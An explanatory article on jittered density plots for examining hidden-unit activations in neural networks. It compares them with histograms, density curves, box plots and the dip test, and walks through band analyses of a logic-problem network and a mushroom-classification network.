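# Jittered plots and related graphs for inspecting the activity of neural network units

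## What a unit's activity is and how a jittered plot shows it

A jittered plot is a graph of the activity of one unit in an artificial neural network. Each dot stands for one input to the network, such as a picture, a word or a row of data. The dot's horizontal position shows how strongly the unit responded to that input. Its height is random, to keep dots with the same value from overlapping. The psychologist Michael Dawson's group at the University of Alberta introduced the graph to neural network research in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (Berkeley, Dawson, Medler et al., 1995). Later researchers used it to check whether a unit responds to only one kind of thing, such as a letter, a word or a class of objects.

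The Alberta group was responding to the complaint that a trained network may give the right answers, but what it has learned is stored in a mass of numbers that nobody wrote. Mozer and Smolensky remarked in 1989 that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo", and the psychologist McCloskey argued in 1991 that networks should not count as theories of human cognition. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, quote both remarks and present the jittered plot as part of their answer.

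### Units, weights and activations

A neural network consists of many small processing elements called units, usually arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, and the last, the output layer, holds the network's answer. Any layer between them is a hidden layer, and its units are hidden units. Most jittered plots show hidden units, because the designer specifies the right answers for the output layer, but training determines what each hidden unit responds to.

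A unit computes its net input by multiplying each number it receives by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant called the bias. A fixed rule called the activation function then turns the net input into the unit's activation, which is the number the unit passes on. With inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and bias b, the net input is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b, and the activation is f(z). Two common choices for f appear in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns every net input into a number between 0 and 1. The rectifier, max(0, z), leaves positive net inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The Alberta group mostly used a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, function instead. Training makes many small changes to the weights, and often to the biases, until the network gives the right answers.

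Take a unit with three inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights 2, 2 and −4 and a bias of −1. If the first two inputs are on and the third is off, the net input is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the logistic function turns it into an activation of 0.95. Switching the third input on lowers the net input to −1 and the activation to 0.27. Three on-off inputs allow eight patterns in all:

| Input pattern | Net input | Activation (logistic) | Activation (rectifier) |
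|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | −5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 |

### What an average or a list of top inputs leaves out

The unit in the table has eight activations, one for each input pattern, and a description of its activity has to cover all eight. In a network trained on thousands of examples, each unit has a distribution of thousands of activations. The mean of the eight logistic activations is 0.38, a value that none of the eight patterns produces. The three patterns that activate the unit most strongly all have the third input off and at least one of the other two on, which describes fairly well what excites the unit. But a list of the top patterns leaves out that the unit responds identically when all the inputs are off and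 when all are on, because those two patterns are in the middle of the table.

The loss can be larger in a network trained on a real task. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a hidden unit from the 1995 network, which had learned to classify 576 short logic problems. The problems fell into three groups of 192, with average activations of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. The mean over all 576 is 0.32, which is far from every group. A list of the 50 or even the 150 strongest inputs would contain only problems from the group at 0.82, and a reader of the list would probably conclude that the unit picks out one kind of problem and ignores the rest. Yet the two weaker groups are just as orderly, since each contains only problems with one particular logical connective. Activations alone cannot show whether the rest of the network uses a gap as small as the one between 0.03 and 0.11, but a reader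 who hadn't seen the gap wouldn't think to ask.

### Where the graph comes from

Statisticians had been making a similar case about data in general for decades. Exploratory data analysis is the practice of examining data closely, mostly through graphs, before fitting models or testing hypotheses. The name is most closely associated with John W. Tukey of Princeton, whose 1977 textbook opens by calling it "detective work". *Rememberances of Things EDA* (Friendly, 2022) traces the movement to a paper Tukey published in 1962, when many statisticians regarded pictures as a poor substitute for precise estimates.

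Tukey kept exploratory analysis separate from confirmatory analysis. Hoaglin (2003), in *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis*, explains that this separation let exploration proceed without a fixed framework and left the systematic assessment of the strength of evidence to confirmatory analysis. Hoaglin also lists "revelation" among the main themes of the exploratory approach, meaning the use of displays to bring out unexpected features along with familiar ones. A jittered plot is an exploratory tool. It can suggest that a unit sorts its inputs into groups, but someone then has to check what the members of each group have in common.

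The jittered plot comes from a 1983 textbook, *Graphical Methods for Data Analysis*, by Chambers, Cleveland, Kleiner and Paul Tukey. Chambers worked at Bell Labs, where he helped build a graphics system on the programming language S, the forerunner of R. Dawson and Medler cite pages 19 to 21 of the textbook for the random scatter in their plots.

The textbook used jitter to deal with overplotting, which is when several points are drawn in the same place and a reader cannot tell how many there are. This happens when measurements are rounded. SAS's *Jittering to prevent overplotting in statistical graphics* (2011), a post by the statistician Rick Wicklin, uses an example from the 1983 text, the length and width of the petals of 50 iris flowers in whole millimetres. Only 22 points are visible because the flowers have only 22 distinct pairs of values. The overlap also makes a correct regression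 line look too low, because most of the hidden flowers have petals 2 mm wide and lie below the line. Adding a little random noise to each value makes all 50 flowers visible.

How much noise to add is a matter of judgement. According to Wicklin, the 1983 text scales it to 4 or 10 percent of the range of the data, which should be enough to reduce the overlap but "not so big as to seriously corrupt the data". Stahel and Maechler's jitter function for R, which cites the same textbook, has a setting that shifts each value by up to 2 percent of the range in either direction, giving the same total width of 4 percent.

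The worry about corrupting the data applies to the iris plot because both of its axes show measurements, so any noise shifts a measured value. A plot of one unit's activations uses only one axis for data, so noise can be added along the other without changing any measured value. *Simple Plots*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Auckland, describes jitter for a single variable as spreading the points at right angles to the data axis.

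The direction of the noise therefore matters. Applying the 10 percent rule to the activations of Berkeley's logic unit, rather than to the heights of the dots, would move each dot up to 0.04 to the left or right, because the group averages span about 0.8. This would nearly close the gap between the groups at 0.03 and 0.11.

### Drawing the plot

Berkeley gives the procedure as a recipe, and the part of it that produces the graph comes to this:

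1. Train the network, then freeze its weights. If they went on changing from one input to the next, the dots would describe slightly different units.
2. Present every input in the set to the network, one after another. The Alberta group used the whole training set.
3. Record the activation of every hidden unit for every input.
4. For one unit, draw a horizontal axis that covers its possible activations, and place one dot per input at the activation that input produced.
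5. Move each dot up or down by a random amount and leave its horizontal position alone.
6. Repeat the last two steps for each of the other units.

For the logistic unit in the table above, step 4 shows only five marks for eight inputs, because three pairs of patterns share an activation. Step 5 separates the dots in each pair, so all eight are visible, in five columns. Dawson and Medler made the same kind of plot for each of the four hidden units in a network that had learned from 8,124 descriptions to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones. Each plot had 8,124 dots.

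The height of a dot carries no information; Berkeley calls the vertical component "purely heuristic". This is easy to forget because the eye groups dots both vertically and horizontally. The Auckland slides point out that independent draws from a uniform distribution leave clusters and gaps that can look like structure, so a cluster halfway up the plot may be an accident. A sizable real group forms a column from the bottom of the strip to the top, with emptier space to its left and right. Redrawing the plot with new random numbers moves the accidental clusters but leaves the columns in place.

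According to Wicklin, the 1983 text also covers a systematic version of jittering, which uses no random numbers and places repeated values at regular offsets from each other, but this works only for small data sets. The Auckland slides recommend "texturing", a mixture of random and regular offsets that John and Paul Tukey described in a 1990 technical memorandum, and describe it as unfortunately little known. None of these methods helps much when there are too many dots, because many thousands in a narrow strip will cover each other whatever their heights. For large data sets, Wicklin suggests transparent markers. The mushroom network's plots have 8,124 dots each, enough for this to matter.

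The Alberta papers call this graph a "jittered density plot". "Density" here refers to how crowded the dots are. Where many inputs produce similar activations, the dots lie close together and the strip looks dark. Readers who know current statistical software will expect a density plot to be a smooth curve that estimates how common each value is, but these plots have no curve and involve no smoothing.

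### Recording from units and from brain cells

Berkeley compares the recording step with single-cell recording in neuroscience, in which a researcher places a fine electrode at one neuron, presents a series of stimuli and notes how the cell responds to each. Dawson and Medler call their version "wiretapping". The methods are similar in that both record one element of a larger system without disturbing it. Recording from a network is much easier, though, because a program can record every hidden unit for every input in the training set, whereas an electrode reaches only a few of the brain's cells and an experiment has time for a limited number of stimuli. A neuron's response to the same stimulus also varies between presentations, but a simple network with frozen weights returns the same activation each time. The sideways spread of the dots within a column therefore comes from differences between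 the inputs, not from measurement error.

*Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000), part of the manual for a set of software tools built around the 1995 method, shows a jittered plot and a histogram of the same hidden unit. The histogram counts how many inputs fall into each interval of activation, while the jittered plot shows each input as a separate dot. Users could divide the jittered plot into groups by dragging separators.

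The tools could also plot a unit's net input instead of its activation. *Density Plots* (Gunay, 2000), another page of the manual, lists a separate module for this. In the table above, the five distinct net inputs are evenly spaced, two apart. The logistic function turns the step from −1 to 1 into a gap of 0.46 between activations, but the step from −5 to −3 into a gap of only 0.04. The lowest columns would therefore almost touch in a plot of activations but be well apart in a plot of net inputs. With the rectifier, five of the eight patterns produce an activation of exactly zero, so only a plot of net inputs can show differences among them.

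## What jittered plots show and hide compared with histograms, density curves and box plots

Histograms and box plots are good enough for many purposes, and most statistical software draws them more readily than jittered plots. The logic unit that Berkeley describes, with its three groups of inputs, is a harder test of these graphs. In a simplified example, the unit has 576 activations, with 192 of them within 0.01 of each of three values: 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. No activation falls between 0.04 and 0.10, or between 0.12 and 0.81. On an axis 600 pixels long, a jittered plot shows three columns of dots, each about 12 pixels wide, with about 36 empty pixels between the first two.

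The other graphs start from the same 576 numbers, and all but one leave some choice to the analyst:

| Graph | How to draw it | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Jittered plot | Put one dot per input at its activation and at a random height | Height of the strip, size and opacity of the dots |
| Histogram | Divide the axis into intervals, called bins, and draw a bar for the number of inputs in each | Width and starting point of the bins |
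| Kernel density curve | Centre a small smooth bump on every activation and add up the bumps | Width of the bumps, called the bandwidth |
| Box plot | Draw a box around the middle half of the data, a line at the median, and whiskers outward | Rule for the length of the whiskers |
| Violin plot | Mirror a density curve and put a narrow box plot inside it | Bandwidth |
| Beeswarm or dot plot | Put one dot per input, then push or stack the dots until none overlap | Dot size and packing method |
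| Empirical cumulative curve | At each activation, plot the share of inputs at or below it | Nothing |

### The logic unit in each graph

With bins 0.1 wide, the histogram has three bars of 192 inputs each, covering 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.9. The first two look like one block, just as they would if 384 inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. Halving the bin width makes the gap visible, because the bin from 0.05 to 0.10 is empty.

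Analysts often accept whatever bin width the software picks. R and the graphics library D3 use Sturges' rule by default, according to *Looks Good To Me* (Correll, Li and colleagues, 2018), an experiment on how well people spot flaws in data. The rule calculates the number of bins from the number of data points and suits data with a single bell-shaped peak. For 576 inputs it gives 11 bins, each about 0.07 wide, and the first two groups again land in neighbouring bars. The Freedman–Diaconis rule gives narrower bins than Sturges' rule on bell-shaped data but wider ones here. Its bin width increases with the range covered by the middle half of the data, which for this unit runs from the lowest group to the highest. The bins are almost 0.2 wide, so both lower groups fall into one bar.

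A kernel density curve has no bins, but the bandwidth causes the same trouble. If the bumps are normal curves, the height of the density curve at activation x is

f(x) = (1/n) Σ φₕ(x − xᵢ)

where n is the number of inputs, xᵢ is the activation for input i, and φₕ is the normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation h. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward further out. Halfway between two equal curves, their sum has a dip only if both bend upward there, so the centres have to be more than two standard deviations apart. The two lower groups are 0.08 apart, which means that any h above about 0.04 merges them. At h = 0.05 they share a single peak at 0.07, an activation that no input produces. At h = 0.02 there are two peaks, and the curve between them falls to roughly 30 percent of their height, although no inputs lie there at all. Silverman's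 rule, the default in R, gives an h of about 0.09 for these data, so an analyst who keeps the default won't see the gap.

Smoothing also extends the curve past the ends of the scale. At h = 0.05, almost a tenth of the area under the curve lies below zero, although neither a logistic nor a Gaussian unit can have a negative activation. *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions* (2019), a comparison of violin plots and their relatives, argues that the tails of such plots should never extend past the range of the data. The alternative it proposes switches to jittered dots when the data contain only a few distinct values, because a density curve is unsuitable for them. Small networks with only a few on-off inputs often produce such data.

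The box plot is the worst of these graphs at showing separate groups. Its box runs from the first quartile, below which a quarter of the data lie, to the third, above which another quarter lie, and a line marks the median. In the logic unit, the first quartile falls in the group at 0.03, the median in the group at 0.11 and the third quartile in the group at 0.82. The result is a long box with a line near its left end, which most readers would take for a single lopsided distribution. It would look the same if a quarter of the inputs were spread evenly between 0.11 and 0.82. *Teru Teru Bōzu* (Correll, 2023), a critique of charts that combine several of these graphs, cites data sets with one peak, two peaks and heavy skew that all give the same box plot. A violin plot adds a density curve to the box, so it can show the groups, but only if the bandwidth is small enough.

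Montalcini and Rousseeuw (2025), in *The bixplot*, modify the box plot to show separate clusters. Their software first tests whether the data have a single peak. If the data fail the test, the software sorts the values into clusters and draws a separate box and density curve for each, with a short line for every data value. By default it looks for clusters only when there are at least 30 values, to reduce the risk of finding them in noise.

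Beeswarms and dot plots keep one dot per input, as jittered plots do, but they pile the dots up so that a taller pile contains more inputs. Some of them move dots sideways to do this. As Correll explains, a beeswarm program may leave a dot some distance from its true position, and Wilkinson's version of the dot plot stacks neighbouring dots and centres the stack on their average. The piles also need vertical space. With dots 4 pixels across, each group in the logic unit would make a pile three dots wide and 64 dots high, or about 256 pixels.

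The empirical cumulative curve has no settings to adjust. For the logic unit, it climbs from 0 to one third between 0.02 and 0.04, stays level until 0.10, climbs to two thirds by 0.12, stays level until 0.81 and then climbs to 1. Each level stretch is a gap between groups, and the height of each climb is that group's exact share of the inputs. However, readers have to judge crowding from the steepness of the line, and small groups are hard to see. Six stray inputs out of 576 would raise a curve 250 pixels tall by less than 3 pixels, while a jittered plot would show them as six dots away from the rest.

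### When the dots run together

A jittered plot is best at showing stray dots and empty spaces. It is much worse at showing how many inputs a crowded column contains. Suppose a column is 6 pixels wide and 100 high, and each dot fills one of its 600 pixels. If 4,000 dots fall there at random, each pixel gets nearly seven on average, and only about one pixel stays blank. The column already looks solid, so another 4,000 dots would make no visible difference. Printed dots usually cover more than one pixel, so columns can realistically fill up like this in plots as large as the mushroom network's.

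Making the dots partly transparent helps up to a point. If each dot is 10 percent opaque, 4,000 dots make the column about half as dark as solid black on average, and 8,000 make it about three quarters as dark. The two cases now look different, but a lone dot is so faint that a reader may well miss it. Correll and colleagues point out that the right opacity depends on the data, but the software they examined used a fixed value, usually full opacity.

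Drawing a random tenth of the dots thins the column just as much and keeps each remaining dot black. Rare inputs are again easy to miss, since a group of five disappears completely from 59 percent of such samples. A quantile dot plot avoids random sampling by drawing a fixed number of dots that each stand for an equal share of the inputs. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) favours it in many cases over histograms and density curves. For the mushroom network, though, a plot of 100 dots would have one for every 81 inputs, so a group of twenty might not show up at all.

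*Blue Noise Plots* (van Onzenoodt, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to spread dots more evenly in height while keeping them at their exact activations, to avoid the accidental clusters and overlap that jitter leaves. The program starts from ordinary jitter and gives each dot the patch of the plot that is closer to it than to any other dot. It then moves every dot up or down towards the middle of its patch, recalculates the patches and repeats.

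The drawback of this method is the height it requires. *Blue Noise Plots* gives that height as the square of the distance between dots times the number of dots per pixel of width at the most crowded point. The column of 4,000 dots has 667 per pixel of width, so one-pixel dots would need a plot 667 pixels tall, and dots 4 pixels across would need more than 10,000. The method is therefore unusable for a large network trained on tens of thousands of inputs unless the analyst thins the data first.

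Correll's more basic objection to jitter is that a graph of the same data should look the same each time. He shows sets of ten jittered plots in which exactly two have identical data, and the pair is very hard to find because the random heights differ. Density curves of the same ten data sets make the match easy to see. He recommends dropping jitter, leaving the marks on a single line and adding a density curve to show where they are crowded.

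The objection matters little when an analyst is looking for groups of inputs in one unit, because redrawing the plot leaves the columns in place. It matters more when the analyst compares two units, or one unit before and after further training. Giving each input the same random height in every plot would help, since any difference between two plots would then come from the activations. The density curve that Correll would add is also useful, as long as it doesn't use the default bandwidth.

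### How well people read these graphs

All this assumes that readers notice a gap when there is one. Correll and colleagues tested this by asking people to find the odd one out in lineups of 20 small charts. Nineteen charts showed 50 random values from the same bell-shaped distribution. The other had a flaw affecting 10, 15 or 20 of its 50 values: a gap in the middle, a clump of outliers or a spike of identical values. The charts were histograms, density curves or dot plots, each at three settings, which made 81 lineups. The researchers recruited 32 people online and excluded two who got every practice item wrong. Guessing would be correct 5 percent of the time.

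Participants picked the flawed chart 48.6 percent of the time, even though they knew which kind of flaw to look for. Spikes were the easiest to find, at 58.8 percent, and gaps, which separate one group of inputs from another, were the hardest, at 38.6 percent. Participants found the gap in 46.8 percent of the dot plots, 43.5 percent of the density curves and 25.5 percent of the histograms. The difference between dot plots and density curves could be due to chance, but histograms were clearly worse. Density curves were best for outliers, at 64.3 percent, compared with about 40 percent for each of the other two.

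The settings also made a large difference. People found the gap in 7 percent of the histograms with the 7 bins that Sturges' rule recommends for 50 values, barely better than guessing, and in 36 percent with 14 bins. In one dataset with a spike of ten identical values, 35 percent of people found the right chart when the data were drawn as heavily smoothed density curves, compared with 85 percent when they were drawn as faint dots.

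These results favour graphs with one dot per value, but they are only indirect evidence about jittered plots. The dots in the experiment lay on a single line, without jitter, and were drawn with an opacity of 0.35 or less, because at 0.7 even 50 of these rather large dots merged into a nearly solid bar. Fifty values are also far fewer than the thousands in a typical plot of a unit, and the participants had no stake in the data or expert knowledge of it. A crowdsourced study by van Onzenoodt and colleagues did test jittered plots directly, and it reports that people did better with evenly spaced dots than with jittered ones.

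A graph that is good for finding gaps may be poor for other tasks. *Comparing Overlapping Data Distributions Using Visualization* (2023) asked people to judge whether two samples came from the same source, and they were more accurate with idealised bell curves than with histograms or dots. Detail probably makes averages harder to compare. In *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions* (2023), people fitted a normal curve to a graph by eye. They placed the centre fairly well and did best with strip plots, which show each value as a mark on a line, but they generally made the curve too wide, as if it had to cover every value. People may also overestimate the spread of a column of dots when they judge it by eye.

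Lineups are also useful outside experiments. Hofmann, Follett and colleagues (2012), in *Graphical Tests for Power Comparison of Competing Designs*, note that in simulations people looking at lineups detect real effects about as well as classical statistical tests do. An analyst who thinks a unit has two groups could hide its plot among 19 plots of simulated data with one peak and ask a colleague to pick out the real one. If the colleague can't, the gap between the groups may be due to chance.

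### Testing for more than one peak

Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985, makes a similar comparison by calculation. It uses the cumulative curve. When a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, as *Correlated orientations of the axes of large quasar groups on Gpc scales* (2022), an astronomy paper that applies the test, explains. A level stretch followed by a new climb breaks the pattern. The dip measures how badly:

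Dip(F) = min over G of [ max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| ]

The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed cumulative curve, F, and the cumulative curve, G, of a distribution with one peak, where G is chosen to make that gap as small as possible. *Incorporating User's Preference into Attributed Graph Clustering* (2020) gives the dip's range as 0 to just under 0.25.

For the logic unit, the dip is about 0.16 because G cannot match the observed curve's long level stretch from 0.12 to 0.81. After its peak, G can only get flatter, so it cannot stay level and then climb by a third. The closest G rises steadily across the stretch, from 0.16 below the observed curve to 0.16 above it.

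To decide whether a dip is larger than chance would produce, the software draws many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely. *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (2020) defines the p-value as the share of those samples whose dip is at least as large as the observed one. The uniform distribution is the strictest comparison because its samples tend to have larger dips than samples from other single-peaked distributions. Dips in uniform samples of 576 values seldom exceed 0.025, so the logic unit fails the test for a single peak by a wide margin.

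The test needs no bin width or bandwidth, the choices that made the histogram and the density curve unreliable. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) reports that it is faster and performs better than its two main alternatives, one of which depends on a kernel density curve. However, the test doesn't count the groups. If the 384 lower activations of the logic unit lay evenly between 0.02 and 0.12, with no gap, the dip would still be 0.16, because the long stretch above them determines it. To check the smaller gap, the analyst has to run the test again on the lower activations alone, which gives a dip of about 0.19. In practice, someone has to look at a graph first or use a program that repeats the test on parts of the data.

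The dip test can also miss small groups. A distant group cannot raise the dip by more than half its share of the inputs, so ten stray inputs out of 576 add less than 0.01, although they would be obvious in a jittered plot. In very large sets, a departure from a single peak can be statistically significant even when it is too slight to see. *Z-Dip* (2025) proposes a standardised version of the test with one threshold for all sample sizes, plus a separate correction for distortion in large samples. The p-value also assumes that the inputs are a random sample from a larger population. When the inputs are a complete set of problems that the designers wrote, the p-value is better treated as a guide to the size of the gap than as a probability of error.

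Testing every unit in a network raises the risk of false alarms. Among 100 hidden units that each have a single peak, a test at the 0.01 level could flag one by chance. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014), which applies the dip test to many variables at once, divides the error rate by the number of variables and by the number of data points. For 100 units and 576 inputs, this lowers the 0.01 level to less than two in ten million for each unit. The logic unit's dip would probably still be significant, but the dip of a unit with a fainter second peak might not be.

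## Small networks read band by band: logic problems and mushrooms

A gap in a jittered plot shows that a unit separates two sets of inputs, but not what the inputs in each set have in common. Berkeley, Dawson, Medler, Schopflocher and Hornsby developed a way to find out in their 1995 paper on the logic network. They mark off each separate cluster of dots, which they call a band, and then search the inputs in that band for shared properties. (One library record lists the 1995 paper under Dawson and Porcello, but the Alberta group's later papers cite it under the five names.)

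### From bands to definite features

Berkeley sets out the method in five steps. The first three are to train the network, record the activity of its hidden units with the weights frozen, and draw a jittered plot for each unit. The fourth is to identify the bands in each plot. The fifth is to find each band's "definite features", the input properties that every pattern in the band shares.

The group designed the method for value units, whose Gaussian activation function makes them most active at one net input and less active on either side of it. Dawson and Medler mention that the 1995 study did not find bands to be typical of logistic units. The shape of the activation function is a major reason for this.

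Berkeley defines two kinds of definite feature, both for inputs coded as bits. A unary definite feature is a single bit that has the same value in every pattern in the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of bits that are perfectly correlated across the band, positively if they are always equal and negatively if they are always opposite.

The three-input example unit with weights 2, 2 and −4 has both unary and binary features. Its column at 0.05 contains the patterns 1 0 1 and 0 1 1. In both, the third bit is 1, which is a unary feature, and the first two bits are opposite, which is a binary feature. The third input is therefore on together with exactly one of the others. The column at 0.27 contains 0 0 0 and 1 1 1. No bit is constant across these patterns, but any two bits always agree, so a search for constant bits alone would find nothing.

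In practice, simple statistics are enough to find both kinds. Gunay (2000), in *Analysis on the Input Sets*, describes a display that draws a diamond for each input bit. The diamond is centred on the bit's mean within the band and is as tall as its standard deviation, so a flat diamond at 0 or 1 marks a unary feature. Below the diamonds, a colour-coded grid shows the correlation between every pair of bits, and a correlation of 1 or −1 marks a binary feature. In the example display, three of the six inputs are always 1 and two of the others correlate perfectly.

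The analyst then has to translate the bits back into the terms of the problem. In the logic network, two input bits encode the connective, with 0 1 for "or", 1 1 for "if … then" and 1 0 for "not both … and". If a band contained only "or" and "not both" problems, neither bit would be constant, but the two would always be opposite. This binary feature would mean that the connective is not "if … then".

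### The logic network

The philosopher William Bechtel and the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen published the set of 576 problems in 1991. Each problem is a short argument, such as "If A then B. A. Therefore B." The first premise joins two letters with one of the three connectives, and the second premise and the conclusion each contain one letter. Any of four letters can appear, with or without a "not". The network had to classify each argument by its type and whether it was valid.

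It had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units. Two of the inputs carry the connective. The other twelve are exactly enough for three bits at each of the four letter positions, two to pick the letter and one to show negation. Berkeley gives the bands of two of the hidden units:

| Unit and band | Patterns | Activation | What all the patterns share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8, band A | 192 | 0.03 | The connective is "or" |
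| Unit 8, band B | 192 | 0.11 | The connective is "if … then" |
| Unit 8, band C | 192 | 0.82 | The connective is "not both … and" |
| Unit 3, band A | 456 | 0.00 | No definite features |
| Unit 3, band B | 12 | 0.81 | Both letter matches listed for band C; the connective is "or"; the first letter of the first premise has a "not"; the second premise and the conclusion do not |
| Unit 3, band C | 86 | 0.99 | The first letter of the first premise is also the letter in the conclusion; its second letter is also the letter in the second premise |

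The activations are means for unit 8 and medians for unit 3.

Unit 8 is the logic unit from the earlier examples. Berkeley calls it a connective detector because its bands sort the problems perfectly by connective. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, he argues that one could have known in advance that the network would need this property, because without the connective it could not tell an invalid argument of one type from a valid argument of another. This reasoning gives grounds to expect other networks trained on these problems to detect the connective too, but it came after the analysis, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. It also doesn't imply that a single unit would detect the connective, since the ten hidden units could have represented it jointly.

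Berkeley adds that unit 8 was atypical. Many other units had bands with complicated sets of features that differed from band to band, so no single label fitted the whole unit.

Unit 3 is one of these. Its largest band lies at zero and has no definite features. The 1995 study found such bands near zero in several hidden units and concluded that they collect the patterns to which the other bands are not sensitive. Its abstract reports that "almost all" of the bands had an interpretation, but counting bands can make a unit look more interpretable than it is. Two of unit 3's three bands have definite features, yet together they contain only 98 patterns, or 17 percent of the training set.

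The counts for unit 3 also don't add up. They total 554, which is 22 short of the 576 problems. Berkeley doesn't explain the difference. The missing patterns may lie between the bands, or one of the counts may be a misprint.

A definite feature is true of every pattern in a band, but it may also be true of patterns outside the band. In unit 3, for example, every pattern in band B has both of the features listed for band C. Anyone who used those two features to predict an activation of 0.99 would be wrong about at least 12 problems.

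Band B's features do pick out a recognisable kind of argument, though. The 12 patterns are all fallacies, which is a more useful description than the list of features. For example, "Not A or B. B. Therefore A." has all the features. Every argument with them is invalid, because the premises would all still hold if A were false.

### The network's version of modus ponens

Modus ponens is the argument form "If A then B. A. Therefore B." Berkeley reports that every valid modus ponens problem produces the same combination of bands across the ten hidden units, numbered 0 to 9. Units 2, 7 and 8 are in band B, and the other seven are in band A. (His verbal explanation also puts unit 1 in band B, which contradicts this list, so one of the two is a mistake.) Band B of unit 8 is the "if … then" band. Unit 3 is in band A, which has no definite features. This makes sense because its bands B and C require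 the first letter of the first premise to return in the conclusion, and in modus ponens that letter returns in the second premise. An analyst who reads the bands together can therefore use even a band without definite features to rule something out.

Berkeley then compares the properties associated with this combination with the textbook rule. In his notation, the textbook rule has five conditions:

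- The connective is "if … then".
- The first letter of the first premise is the letter in the second premise.
- The second letter of the first premise is the letter in the conclusion.
- The first letter has a "not" in both of its places or in neither.
- The second letter has a "not" in both of its places or in neither.

The network's version has the first four conditions but not the fifth. According to Berkeley, the restricted training set made the fifth unnecessary. This implies that the set contained no problem that breaks only the fifth condition, such as "If A then B. A. Therefore not B.", because the network would have had to learn to reject it.

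The missing condition also makes the interpretation testable. If the network uses only the four conditions, it should accept "If A then B. A. Therefore not B." as valid modus ponens. A researcher could present that problem to the frozen network, and a rejection would mean that the analysis had missed something.

Berkeley reports that all valid modus ponens problems produce this combination of bands, but not whether any other problem does. If another type of problem did, the combination would not be enough to identify modus ponens, and the output units would have to rely on differences in activation within the bands.

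Berkeley found similarly close parallels between the network's other rules and those of natural deduction, the standard system of step-by-step proof in logic. He suggests that the traditional rules may be the only way to determine validity, but treats this as an empirical question. A single network trained on 576 problems can't settle it, especially since that network worked without one of the traditional conditions. *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* (1997) claims more modestly that a network's internal structure can look very "classical", that is, like a program that works with symbols and rules. Whether the bands are symbols is a separate dispute, in which *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls Berkeley's conclusion premature.

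### The mushroom network

The mushroom problem is much larger than the logic problem, but the network that learned it is smaller. Its 8,124 patterns are hypothetical descriptions of mushrooms from 23 species. Each description has 21 features, such as odour, gill spacing and ring type. A species can appear many times because, for example, it grows in several habitats. Of the descriptions, 4,208 are of edible mushrooms and 3,916 are of mushrooms that are poisonous or of unknown edibility.

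Dawson and Medler trained a network with four hidden value units and one output value unit to produce 1 for an edible mushroom and 0 for any other. It classified every pattern correctly after 108 passes through the set. All four hidden units had clear bands, and almost all the bands had many definite features.

Units 1 and 3 respond to inedible mushrooms. All the mushrooms in bands B and C of unit 1 have a foul odour. Bands B and C of unit 3 also contain only inedible mushrooms, but these share a combination of features, including free gills, close gill spacing and a white veil. Their ring is pendant if they have no bruises and of some other type if they do.

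Unit 2 is harder to label. Its bands go up to at least the letter K, and some of them mix edible and poisonous mushrooms. In band H, the bruised mushrooms smell of almond or anise, a sign that they are edible, and the unbruised ones smell foul or musty, a sign that they are poisonous. The two kinds also differ in gill spacing and ring type, but both have free, narrow gills and a single ring.

Unit 0 responds strongly to a particular class of edible mushrooms. All the mushrooms in band C smell of almond or anise. Band D contains some mushrooms with those odours and some edible ones with no odour. Band B contains mushrooms almost identical to the odourless ones in band D, except that they have bruises, which makes them poisonous.

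Of the edible mushrooms, 4,064, or 97 percent, fall into band A of all four units, where there is little or no activity. Dawson and Medler conclude that the network classifies these mushrooms as edible because it finds no poisonous features in them. The network would also classify an unfamiliar poisonous mushroom as edible if it left all four units inactive.

The other 144 edible mushrooms activate unit 2 strongly, as some poisonous ones do. They fall into three combinations of bands, with 48 mushrooms in each. Units 1 and 3 are in band A in all three. One combination pairs band C of unit 0 with band H of unit 2, and the other two pair band D of unit 0 with either band J or band K of unit 2.

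Dawson and Medler describe the combination of units 0 and 2 as an AND operation. Unit 2 narrows the choice to a group of related mushrooms, and unit 0 picks out the edible members of that group. For example, the 48 edible mushrooms in band H of unit 2 are the ones that are also in band C of unit 0.

Dawson and Medler don't explain the arithmetic behind this, but the training details suggest how the output unit could do it. The output unit is a value unit with a bias of zero, so its activation is highest when its net input is zero. If all four hidden units are inactive, they contribute almost nothing, so the net input stays near zero and the answer is "edible". Strong activity in unit 2 alone would move the net input away from zero and lower the output. For the 144 exceptions, unit 0's contribution therefore has to cancel unit 2's. Gaussian activations are never negative, so the weights from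 the two units must have opposite signs.

The three combinations fit this explanation. If the letters run from low to high activation, as they do in the logic network, the lower of unit 0's two edible bands occurs with the lowest of the three bands in unit 2, and the higher one occurs with the other two. A larger contribution from unit 0 would be needed to cancel a larger one from unit 2.

It also explains why the network needs both units, even though bands C and D of unit 0 contain only edible mushrooms and a person could sort the 144 exceptions by hand using unit 0 alone. In the network, strong activity in unit 0 alone would also move the output unit's net input away from zero, so an edible mushroom would be classified as poisonous.

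### Choosing the bands by eye

These interpretations depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between bands. Berkeley calls this "arguably the most crucial step", but his recipe has no rule for it beyond looking at the plot.

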